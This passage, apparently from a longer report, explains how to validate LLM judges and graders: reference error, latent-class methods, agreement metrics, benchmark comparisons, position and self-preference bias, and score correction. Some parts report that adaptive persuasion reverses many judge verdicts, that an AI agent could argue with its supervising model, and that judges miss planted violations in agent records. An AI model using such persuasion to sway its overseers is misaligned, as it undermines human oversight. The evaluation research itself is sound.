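Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that no standard can ever be securely certified. Mahran describes an evaluator by the distinctions it can draw. Inputs that the evaluator can't tell apart belong to the same *cell*, and its cells together form its *partition*. Mahran's one axiom is that an agent's output depends on an input only through what the agent perceives. An evaluator must therefore give the same output for every input in a cell.

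In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions to math problems but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning can be valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. A longer rubric won't help if it still covers only the final answer. A second observer who reads only the reasoning can't tell the answers apart, but the two together can distinguish all twenty kinds.

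The judge can't certify that it draws every distinction it needs. If it treats a valid and a flawed solution alike when it sees them separately, it has no way to notice. An evaluator that draws finer distinctions could notice, but someone would then have to certify that evaluator, and so on. With a finite set of inputs, the chain would end at an agent that can tell every input from every other. The theory gives no reason to think that any actual agent can do this. An agent that can't do it also couldn't confirm that another agent can, so every certificate depends on an evaluator that nobody has certified.

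This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they are strong. Mahran treats any two inputs as either distinguishable or not, and assumes that agents carry no memory from one test to the next. Real discrimination is noisy and a matter of degree, as Mahran acknowledges. The conclusion is also about certification, which is more than validation needs. Roxanne's dipstick checks didn't certify her gauge, but they gave her good reason to trust it. A grader also needs to make only the distinctions that matter for its task.

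The limit on self-knowledge holds only for inputs that the evaluator sees separately, which leaves many cases uncovered. Someone who can't feel the difference between baths at 40.0°C and 40.3°C can read two different numbers off a thermometer. This shows only that the thermometer distinguishes the baths, not that its readings are right. But comparisons like Regnault's and Pouillet's can provide evidence about whether they are right, and these require only eyes good enough to read a scale. People built instruments far more sensitive than their own hands this way, without a better instrument to certify them. Mahran doesn't deny that there are facts to find out, only that anything can finally guarantee an evaluator's ability to establish them.

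The same theory gives a rule for choosing a reference. Adding an evaluator helps a group distinguish more inputs only if the new evaluator can tell apart two inputs that the others confuse. A second copy of a judge can't do this, although averaging the copies' verdicts may reduce random noise. A reference based only on final answers can't show whether a judge detects flawed reasoning, however many items it covers.

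### How an imperfect reference distorts the result

Suppose a grader is right on 95% of items and the reference is right on 90%. Each verdict is pass or fail, and the two err independently. The expected results over 1,000 items are as follows.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Grader wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

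They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there are only two possible verdicts. If *g* is the grader's accuracy and *r* is the reference's, then:

agreement = *g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*) = 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%

The grader is right in 95 of the 140 cases where it disagrees with the reference. An evaluator who treats the reference as the truth will count all 140 as grader errors and report that the grader is 86% accurate, which is 9 points too low.

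A worse grader, right on only 90% of items, could make exactly the same errors as the reference. It would then agree with the reference 100% of the time, so a team that picks the grader with the highest agreement would pick the worse one. Partial overlap can have the same effect. The worse grader makes 100 errors in 1,000 items, and if more than 30 of them coincide with the reference's errors, its agreement will exceed 86%. If the errors were independent, about 10 would coincide.

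Knowing the reference's accuracy isn't enough to undo this. If the reference is right 90% of the time, the grader agrees with it 86% of the time, and their errors are independent, the formula gives a grader accuracy of 95%. Without the assumption of independence, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

The distortion can be much worse when one kind of output is rare. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct and 50 are incorrect, and the reference is right about 90% of each kind. It will label 45 of the incorrect outputs as incorrect, but also 95 of the correct ones. A perfect grader would fail only 45 of those 140 outputs, so its measured specificity would be 32%, although its true specificity is 100%. Teams that check graders for rare faults therefore need an especially accurate reference.

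Chen and colleagues give a formula for how shared errors distort the measured improvement when a team improves a system with one judge and evaluates it with another. In the formula, λ is how strongly the second judge shares the first one's bias, from 0 if the second judge's errors are unrelated to that bias to 1 if the team uses the same judge in the same way. If the second judge's other errors average out, the measured improvement differs from the true one by λ times the change in the first judge's bias between the original system and the final one. For example, if that bias inflates the final system's score by 10 points more than the original system's, and λ is 0.5, the second judge will overstate the improvement by 5 points.

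Using a model from another developer doesn't guarantee a λ of zero. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed the same. Judges from other model families also accepted the same kinds of wrong answer. To estimate λ, an evaluator needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias. Chen and colleagues suggest an executable check, an expert panel with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled items.

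### Estimating accuracy when no one knows the truth

If several graders have judged the same items, their rates of agreement can show how accurate each one is, even when nobody knows the right verdicts. Statisticians call methods that do this *latent-class* methods, because the true class of each item is unobserved. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version in 1979 for clinicians who record different answers about the same patients. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests when neither is a perfect standard.

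A simple case with three graders shows how this is possible. Assume that each grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, and that errors are independent. For a grader with accuracy *p*, let *q* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For each pair of graders, let *c* = 2 × agreement − 1. The formula for agreement then simplifies to:

*c*₁₂ = *q*₁ × *q*₂

There are three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns, and solving them gives *q*₁² = *c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ ÷ *c*₂₃. Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 86% of items, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. Then *q*₁² = 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81, so *q*₁ is 0.9 and the first grader is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives 90% for the second and 80% for the third. (Three graders with accuracies of 5%, 10% and 20% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that the graders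 are better than chance.)

The full methods estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. With two tests, there are five unknowns: the two error rates of each test and the share of people who have the disease. The results from one population provide only three independent numbers. Hui and Walter solved this by adding a second population with a different share of diseased people. This adds three more numbers and only one more unknown, as long as the tests have the same error rates in both populations.

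Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess at the right verdicts, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the verdicts, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This resembles epistemic iteration, except that Pouillet could bring in an instrument that worked differently, while the algorithm has only the raters' original verdicts.

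The method depends on the graders' errors being *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know the correct verdict on an item, one grader's mistake doesn't change the probability that another grader is also wrong. Suppose three graders are each 80% accurate, but the first two always make the same mistakes, while the third errs independently. The first two agree with each other on 100% of items, and each agrees with the third on 68%. From these figures, the method effectively treats the duplicated grader as the truth, calculating that the first two are 100% accurate and the third is 68% accurate.

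The three agreement rates would not reveal this, because the equations have an exact solution. A fourth grader would give six agreement rates and four unknowns, so the rates might conflict and expose the problem, though they might not if all four graders share the error. Graders' errors are also unlikely to be independent when some items are harder for everyone. LLM judges are poor candidates for independence because models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, according to a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that Mahran cites. Latent-class estimates are most useful when the raters work in very different ways, and even then the estimates are worth checking against some items with known answers.

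### Adjudicating disagreements

Another approach is to have a third reader examine the items on which two raters disagree. In Chen and colleagues' census of self-improvement research, for example, an LLM-based assistant read the full text of each study and proposed codes for what the study had claimed and tested. A human coder who couldn't see those codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed on 177 of the 900 pairs of codes.

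A third reader settled each disagreement from the full text of the study. The reader saw both codes in an order randomised for each study, without knowing which was which, and had to cite a passage for every decision. The reader upheld the human coder in 174 cases and the AI-assisted first pass in 3. The first pass therefore matched the adjudicated codes on 81% of the 900.

Hiding the source of each code matters because a reader who expects the human to be right may look harder for passages that support the human. The result is lopsided enough to show that the first pass was clearly weaker under the census's rules. It isn't clear how much of the gap was error, because the two codings also followed different interpretations of some rules, and the researchers later clarified those rules. The choice of reference affects the findings. In the census, 60% of all 90 studies that described their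 own systems as self-improving had tested the final system on tasks that played no part in selecting it. In the human-coded sample, the figure was 45%, although some of that difference may be chance.

The third reader looked only at disagreements, so any mistake that the human and the first pass shared on the other 723 codes is still there. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a perfect adjudicator who settles the 140 disagreements corrects 95 of the reference's 100 errors, making the reference 99.5% accurate, if the grader's errors are independent of the reference's. If the grader makes exactly the same errors as the reference, there are no disagreements to settle, and all 100 errors remain.

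Adjudicating only disagreements also inflates the grader's measured accuracy. Items where the grader agreed with the reference still count as agreements, and each disagreement decided in the grader's favour adds another. If the adjudicator settled the 140 disagreements by tossing a coin, the grader's measured accuracy would rise from 86% to about 93%. Having the adjudicator also read a random sample of the agreements helps with both problems. In a sample of 50, the adjudicator should find about 5 errors if the grader and reference share all their mistakes, and probably none if their errors are independent.

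### Items with more than one defensible verdict

Whether a joke is toxic or a summary is fluent may have no single correct answer, whereas Regnault could assume that a bath of water has only one temperature. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. Most validation sets hide this indeterminacy because each rater must choose one option, and their choices are then combined into a single label.

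Forcing raters to choose one label hides whether they would also have accepted the other. Suppose 30% of raters call an output toxic and 70% call it non-toxic. The 70% may all think "toxic" is plainly wrong, or some may consider both labels reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues use β for the share of raters who chose the negative label (here, "non-toxic") but would also have accepted the positive one. If β is 0, only the 30% who chose "toxic" consider it reasonable. If β is 0.3, the share rises to 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 51%. A filter that blocks outputs when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label would allow this output if β is 0 and block it if β is 0.3, although the recorded votes are identical.

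This can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. A judge may accept the same answers as people do but tend to choose "no" in borderline cases where people tend to choose "yes", which lowers its agreement with them on forced choices. A judge that breaks ties the way people do can score higher, even if it is worse at identifying which answers people find reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues measured the effect on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial language models as judges. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allows several answers. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives results for individual tasks. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5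 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

These models are now old, but a more capable judge could still break ties differently from people. More importantly, the datasets didn't record which answers people would have accepted, so Guerdan and colleagues had to try a range of values for the human β, based on those they had measured in the judges. The experiments show how large the problem could be, but not how large it usually is.

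The paper first recommends removing the ambiguity from the task where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, it recommends asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every option they consider reasonable, and comparing how often people and the judge include each option. A team that already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small part of the data and use them to estimate β. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing the true value of β. A team with only forced choices should compare the full spread of votes instead of the majority label.

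Response sets take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a rating from 1 to 100. Not every disagreement is a sign of indeterminacy, because raters also get tired and overlook things. Guerdan and colleagues therefore define the target as the set of answers that a rater would consistently accept when working carefully. If raters settle on one answer after rereading the item and the instructions, their earlier disagreement was probably a mistake, and a single label is appropriate. If they still consider both answers reasonable, either answer from the judge should count as correct.

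## How accurate are current graders when they are checked?

The best LLM judges now agree closely with reference verdicts when a question has a definite right answer. They agree less with people about which of two chat responses is better, but people also disagree with each other about this. Published results are hard to compare because researchers use several measures of agreement, and the same judge can score very well on one and poorly on another.

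### Measures of agreement

*Cohen's kappa*, written κ, is the agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the product of the two raters' rates for each verdict, summed over the verdicts. The grader in the first example passed 65 of 100 answers, and 60 of the 100 were correct, so *p*ₑ is 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.53. The grader agreed with the ground truth on 89% of answers, so its kappa is (0.89 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.77.

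Suppose 95% of a model's answers are correct. A program that passes every answer will agree with the ground truth 95% of the time without examining any of them. Chance agreement is also 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, so the program's kappa is zero.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If the grader in the example keeps its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 80%, but 95% of the answers are now correct, its agreement rises to 94% and its kappa falls to 0.55. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of correct answers is therefore a poor way to choose between graders.

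*Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. It is 87.5% for the example grader on both sets of answers and 50% for the program that passes everything. Norman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Collot and colleagues call it the right metric for LLM judges. It suits judges that compare models, because it shows how much of a real difference between models will appear in their scores. The example grader gave 65% to a model that deserved 60% and 35% to one that deserved 20%, shrinking a gap of 40 points to 30. But balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so it doesn't suit someone who cares much more about one kind.

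Scores on a scale need other measures. *Rank correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the grader's ranking of outputs matches the reference ranking. That is enough for picking the best of several systems, but a grader that marks everything two points too low will still have a perfect rank correlation. *Mean absolute error*, the average distance between the grader's score and the reference score, is more useful when there is a pass mark.

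A grader can rank essays in nearly the right order and still score them inaccurately. In one test with the Judge Reliability Harness, a tool by Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked ten school essays that another model had rewritten at greater length. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the expected scores but were off by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

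### Sampling error

A judge that agrees with experts on 45 of 50 items has measured agreement of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 450 agreements in 500 items, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%.

A judge that makes no mistakes when checked may still make them on other items. If its true error rate is 5%, the probability that it makes no mistakes on 60 random items is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An evaluator who sees no errors in 60 items therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a judge makes no errors on *n* items, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 items without a mistake.

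Evaluators can estimate a grader's false-positive rate only from incorrect outputs. If 5% of outputs are incorrect, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them. Evaluators can include more incorrect outputs, but they should then report sensitivity and specificity separately, because overall agreement on such a sample won't match agreement in normal use. They also learn less from twenty answers to one question than from one answer to each of twenty questions, since a judge that misunderstands the question may misgrade all twenty.

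Dev and colleagues used about ten to sixteen items in most of their tests with RAND's harness, too few to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. Seven correct verdicts out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 89%. On edited records of AI agents at work, three judges each caught 14 of 16 planted violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, a difference too small to show that Claude was the weaker judge. The harness is useful for finding faults worth investigating, but these experiments can't rank the judges.

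### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger study, collecting 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons between chat responses, with human preferences as the reference. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively better, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied its pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

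The table gives kappa for seven of the judges, followed by their raw agreement with the reference.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (84.9%) | 0.841 (96.4%) | 0.898 (95.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (84.8%) | 0.875 (95.6%) | 0.879 (94.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (84.1%) | 0.283 (66.4%) | 0.769 (89.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (83.6%) | 0.606 (81.2%) | 0.879 (94.0%) |
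| GPT-4o | 0.451 (83.2%) | 0.309 (66.7%) | 0.745 (88.3%) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (82.8%) | 0.715 (86.8%) | 0.834 (92.0%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (81.0%) | 0.289 (64.5%) | 0.616 (82.9%) |

Norman and colleagues' main claim is that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges tell better answers from worse ones. For every judge they tested on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They call this gap *kappa deflation* and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because a judge has three options (A, B or tie).

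Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

raw agreement − κ = *p*ₑ × (1 − *p*ₒ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, observed agreement (*p*ₒ) is 0.849. If chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is one third, kappa should be about 0.77, less than 8 points below observed agreement, but the reported kappa is 0.511. Even if the judge had only two options and chance agreement were one half, kappa would be 0.70.

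Ties probably explain most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Raw agreement leaves out every pair that the human marker called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so picking a winner in one of those pairs lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. Suppose people call 15% of pairs a tie and divide the rest evenly between A and B, and the judge never calls a tie. If the judge matches 84.9% of the human verdicts that aren't ties, it matches 72% of all of them. Chance agreement is 42.5%, so kappa is 0.52, almost exactly the reported value.

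RewardBench provides a check because its reference labels have no ties. With two options and chance agreement of one half, the gap should equal the judge's error rate, which averaged 8.8%. The reported gap averaged about 10 points, so chance correction explains most of the gap on RewardBench.

The judges' kappas on MT-Bench are still low, ranging from 0.38 to 0.51, but people don't agree with each other much more than that. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed on 63% of comparisons when ties counted. If chance agreement is one third, that is a kappa of about 0.45, near the middle of the judges' range. The comparison is rough because the two studies treated ties somewhat differently, but it suggests that the low kappas are due more to people disagreeing about chat responses than to bad judging.

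The finding that rankings change between benchmarks is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of this movement is noise. Adjacent judges' kappas on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, and sampling error is about ±0.03, so Llama could easily have come tenth there. But its JudgeBench kappa of 0.283 is far below Minimax's 0.715, and with 350 items that difference is too large to be sampling error.

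The benchmarks also test different abilities. A judge can often tell which response people will like without being able to solve the problem, but identifying a correct proof or program usually takes more skill. For example, across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. A team that validated its judge only on MT-Bench would have seen almost no benefit from upgrading.

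These results may understate how accurate some judges could be. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that several of the models normally do before answering, in order to keep the conditions comparable. This likely matters most on hard problems.

### Position and length

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer appears in a certain place. Qwen 3 8B was highly repeatable but had the strongest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, with a win rate for one position that was 19 points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high repeatability (0.988) and a win rate far from even (12.5 points). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model from the same developer, was only 0.2 points from even.

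This measure of position bias captures only the *net* preference for a position. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed, but its bias was only 2 points because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Some of the changes were probably random variation, since it was also one of the less repeatable judges. The cancellation helps when verdicts are averaged over a benchmark, but the 18% matters more to anyone relying on a single verdict.

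The order of the answers affected most judges more on hard questions. When the answers were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini went from 13% to 38%. Four of the 17 judges tested this way were less affected on the hard questions, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed about 4% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench. Position should matter less when a judge can tell which answer is correct. Running every comparison in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes the net bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

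*Verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, was a common complaint about early LLM judges. In Norman and colleagues' study, however, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure. A correlation also can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the longer answers were slightly worse, a bias towards length could cancel out a preference for quality and leave a correlation near zero.

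A better test changes the length of an answer while keeping its content the same, as RAND's harness does, but the harness's results are hard to interpret. Judges gave lengthened essays the expected score 43% of the time on average, compared with only 38% for exact copies of the original essays. The judges' low accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from the difficulty of matching an exact score on a six-point scale, and the lengthening may have had little effect.

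### Self-preference

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure this bias by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, from OpenAI and Google, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally rated answers from other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

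Even an unbiased judge will choose a given answer both times in many pairs, so they also measured a baseline. They had each model judge pairs written entirely by others and counted how often it chose an answer they had designated in advance. The bias is the rate at which a model chose its own answers minus this baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers in 74% of comparisons and the designated ones in 43%, a bias of 31 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers in 19% and the designated ones in 42%, a bias of 23 points against itself.

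Eight of the twenty models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. But seven of the twenty fell below the researchers' threshold for recognising the better answer when the two differed greatly in quality. One of these, Llama 3.2 3B, seems neutral only because it almost never chose the same answer when their order was swapped. Of the thirteen more capable judges, six still favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral.

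The study's weak point is its definition of equal quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin within which the study counted two answers as equal. When three experts grouped difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic method on about 80% of pairs. Some of the apparent bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality that a judge detected and the scoring models missed. The breakdown by task type is also hard to reconcile with the overall results. One Qwen model has an overall bias of 12 points but a bias of at least 34 points on each of the three main task types, which make up 86% of the questions.

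A judge may also seem to prefer its own answers because it has the same misunderstandings when grading as when answering. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem may approve its own wrong answer, but it might approve the same answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this correction reduced measured self-preference by an average of 99%, and five of eleven models no longer showed any. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the eleven still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers. So self-preference is real, but studies that ignore the difficulty of the questions can greatly exaggerate it.

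A model that approves its own mistakes will get an inflated leaderboard score whether it recognises its own style or can't do the mathematics. The reason matters for the remedy, because switching judges should remove a preference for the model's own style but may not remove a misunderstanding that both judges share.

Medical questions raise the same difficulty. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that judges ranked their own model's answers more favourably than other judges did. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the order of the answers, and when the judges scored answers with a rubric. However, the study has no physicians' verdicts to compare with, so it can't show whether judges favoured their own model's answers out of bias or because those answers were medically better.

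### Repetition and pushback

Judges can change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' responses to 50 prompts, ten times each. Its verdicts were mixed on 10 of the prompts, even with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The same model won overall in all ten runs, so the instability wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know the winner. It would matter more if the two models were closer in quality, or if individual verdicts had consequences.

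In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models as judges of hard, borderline items. The models decided, for example, whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, or whether a response was safe. Repeating the question, adding random characters to the prompt or reordering the arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Challenging the verdicts over ten turns of conversation had a much larger effect.

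The most effective scripted challenge was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. It reversed between 25% and 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. Milder challenges had less effect, and on one task with a five-point scale, a counterargument substantially changed the score in only 2% of cases. When another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, between 62% and 91% of verdicts changed.

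The repeatability of a judge's verdicts was a poor predictor of how it would respond to a challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine judges in the tests without a challenge, changing an average of 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

Choosing borderline items inflates some of these figures. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the share of verdicts that scripted challenges changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The adaptive persuader still changed about 70%.

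Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were from right to wrong, rising to 70% with the adaptive persuader. The judges therefore weren't using the challenges to find their own mistakes. The figures don't show that correct verdicts are especially easy to overturn, because a judge that starts out right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and changes its mind at random will also make 60% of its changes from right to wrong.

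*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Repeating the evaluation changed 2 of 200 verdicts, but arguing against the judge's first verdict changed 49%, and appeals to authority changed 74%. In a second version, the researchers chose which side to argue for without regard to the first verdict, and the rate fell to about 19%. Much of that drop is expected, because if half the arguments happen to support the first verdict, only the other half can change it.

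Most judges are used to give one verdict, with no reply, so the 2% to 9% figure is more relevant to them. The larger numbers matter where someone can contest a decision, such as a user appealing against an automated moderator, or where an AI agent can argue with the model supervising it.

The Meta experiments also suggest a simple way to find doubtful verdicts. The size of the majority among the nine judges before any challenge predicted which verdicts would change, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for a single judge's consistency over repeated runs. A team with access to several models could have people review the items on which the models disagree, though this won't catch mistakes that all the models share.

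### Accuracy by type of task

Automated graders agree most closely with people when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models graded 1,994 answers to factual questions against reference answers. Three trained annotators did the same, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80. Five models had a higher kappa with the annotators than that, up to 0.81, and another 22 were between 0.75 and 0.80, which the researchers considered close enough to count as human-like.

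The formula for agreement in the previous section helps to interpret this. If verdicts are pass or fail and errors are independent, a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as *one* person. It may still be less accurate than a panel. A perfect judge would agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If each person is right 90% of the time, two people agree on 82% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%. Han and colleagues wonder whether their most consistent models were oversimplifying, but greater accuracy would produce the same pattern. (The top-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had also written some of the answers, though its lead was too small to mean much anyway.)

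When a judge has no reference answer, its accuracy depends heavily on which model it is. Han and colleagues note that when JudgeBench appeared in 2024, many strong judges did only slightly better than chance on its hardest comparisons. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was right on 67% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 96%, while guessing would get about half. The best models of early 2026 could therefore check many answers that judges got wrong two years earlier. These results give little evidence about how accurately a model judges answers to problems it cannot solve itself.

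Essays are harder to mark precisely. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared several judges' scores with expert scores on 235 essays by school students. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 13% of the scale. Three administrative assistants with no special training in writing marked a sample of 47 essays, and GPT-4.1's average error on those essays was about 3 percentage points lower than theirs. This is evidence that GPT-4.1 could replace untrained markers at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it doesn't show that the model could replace an expert. Testing that would require comparing GPT-4.1's error with the usual difference between one expert's score and a panel's.

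The report found a similar result in specialised biology, again comparing a model with people who lacked the relevant expertise. On 48 long answers graded by experts with doctorates, GPT-4.1's average error was 12% of the scale, against 19% for three research assistants with little training in biology. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders.

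Giving the judge the original rubric in a single prompt generally worked as well as more elaborate methods, or better. Those methods were having a model rewrite the rubric, breaking the rubric into smaller criteria, and using software to optimise the prompt automatically. The main exception was that smaller models sometimes did better when they checked a long list of criteria one at a time.

One of the failures also shows why a low average error can be misleading. On records of AI agents ordering DNA sequences, four judges with automatically optimised prompts had exactly the same average error, 18.8% of the scale. Most likely they gave every record the same score, which would make them useless for telling good work from bad. Yet their error was about the same as the research assistants' on the biology answers. Reporting rank correlation as well would have made the problem obvious, because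 identical scores don't rank the records.

On safety questions, graders' accuracy depends on how hard the cases are. In the RAND report, GPT-4.1 was off by about 10% of the scale when rating whether chatbots had gone along with harmful requests, where many responses plainly refuse or plainly comply. In RAND's harness experiments, judges had to detect violations hidden in long records of an agent's actions. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 planted violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records that should have passed. These samples are small, but they suggest that judges can err in opposite directions on the same task.

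Performance varies most on subjective qualities. JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench) compares LLM judges with human annotators on 20 language datasets. Norman and colleagues describe it as covering 11 judges, and Han and colleagues report that results varied widely with the model, the type of data and the quality being rated. Bavaresco and colleagues, who created the benchmark, concluded that a judge needs checking against human annotations for each new use. A good result on factual answers is therefore weak evidence that the same model can rate fluency or tone, even if only the rubric changes.

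## How can a score be corrected for a grader's errors?

A team that knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate the score a perfect grader would have given. But the team needs human verdicts to measure those mistakes, and it could use the same verdicts to estimate the score directly. The grader is therefore worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise than the human verdicts alone would. With current LLM judges, the gain in precision is often small and sometimes zero.

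### Working back from the pass rate

A grader passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and incorrect ones at a rate equal to one minus its specificity. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then:

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it passes 58% of a model's answers. The corrected score is (0.58 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.28 ÷ 0.60, or about 47%. If 467 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader passes about 420 of those and about 160 of the 533 incorrect ones, for a total of 580, which matches the 58% pass rate.

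The raw score can be too high or too low. For a model whose true score is 75%, this grader's false passes and false fails cancel out, so the raw score is correct. The raw score is too high for any weaker model and too low for any stronger one. For example, a model whose true score is 95% gets a raw score of 87%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges.

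### Graders that barely tell right from wrong

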